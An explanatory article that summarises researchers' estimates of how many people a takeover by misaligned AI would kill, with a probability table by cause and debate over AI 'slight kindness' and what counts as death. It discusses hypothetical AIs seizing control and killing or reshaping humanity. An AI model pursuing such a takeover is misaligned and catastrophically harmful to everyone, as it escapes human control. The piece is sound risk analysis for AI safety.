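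Greenblatt's estimates have changed several times. In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which implies a one-in-three chance of extinction. Greenblatt lowered the 50 per cent to about a third in a later reply, then to about 20 per cent in an edit to the original comment, which also gave a 40 per cent chance that more than half of people would die. The Redwood Research post, published during the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, gives about a 25 per cent chance of extinction and an average death toll of about half of all people.

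| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill people or remake them | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion has not already killed everyone |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

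Greenblatt's figures for industrial expansion depend heavily on slight kindness. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from trade, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough to save people. Greenblatt raises this a little because some AIs might care a great deal about people and others might not want to expand quickly.

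One reader of the post put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, nearly all of it from trade with aliens. The reader argued that a takeover would be evidence that developers had failed to make the AI care about people in the right way, because an AI that did would probably not have taken over. Replacing the 85 per cent with the reader's figure lowers the 70 per cent to about 10 per cent.

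This is a good reason to expect less kindness from AIs that take over than from AIs in general. But it doesn't justify a figure near zero, because an AI could care a little about people and far more about something else. No experiment has measured how much an AI with that much power would care, so Greenblatt's 85 per cent and the reader's 10 to 15 are both guesses. Greenblatt describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

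### Survival and control

Some of the disagreement about these numbers comes from what people count as death. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he doesn't count replacing people with an improved imitation as sparing them. Greenblatt also counts some changes as deaths, such as rewiring people's brains without their consent so that they become very different. He doesn't count copying someone's brain into a computer as death if that person would accept it after reflection, though others might.

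A larger disagreement is about whether survival matters most. Soares cares mainly about what happens to all the galaxies that humanity's descendants could reach, and thinks it matters far less whether people end up dead, in an alien zoo or running on a computer made from an asteroid. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a tragedy on a cosmic scale if people survived only in a "terrarium", even a happy one.

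Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. The researcher Carl Shulman thought this was probably false, and compared it to a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target would soon wipe out humanity. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares replied that all the plausible outcomes seemed to involve something that clearly counted as death. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if the real prediction was that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he considered that outcome unlikely. Shulman answered that an AI could leave people better off than that using few of its resources.

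Christiano and Greenblatt disagree with Soares about how many people would die in an AI takeover, but all three think a takeover would be terrible. Christiano considers the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and also cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation. Greenblatt doesn't think most people should change what they do about AI based on whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 or 90 per cent.

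The choice still matters to someone who wants to know their own chance of being killed. If the chance of a takeover is 20 per cent and a takeover kills half of all people on average, that person's overall chance of being killed by a takeover is 10 per cent. The chance that people lose control of their future is 20 per cent however many people a takeover kills.
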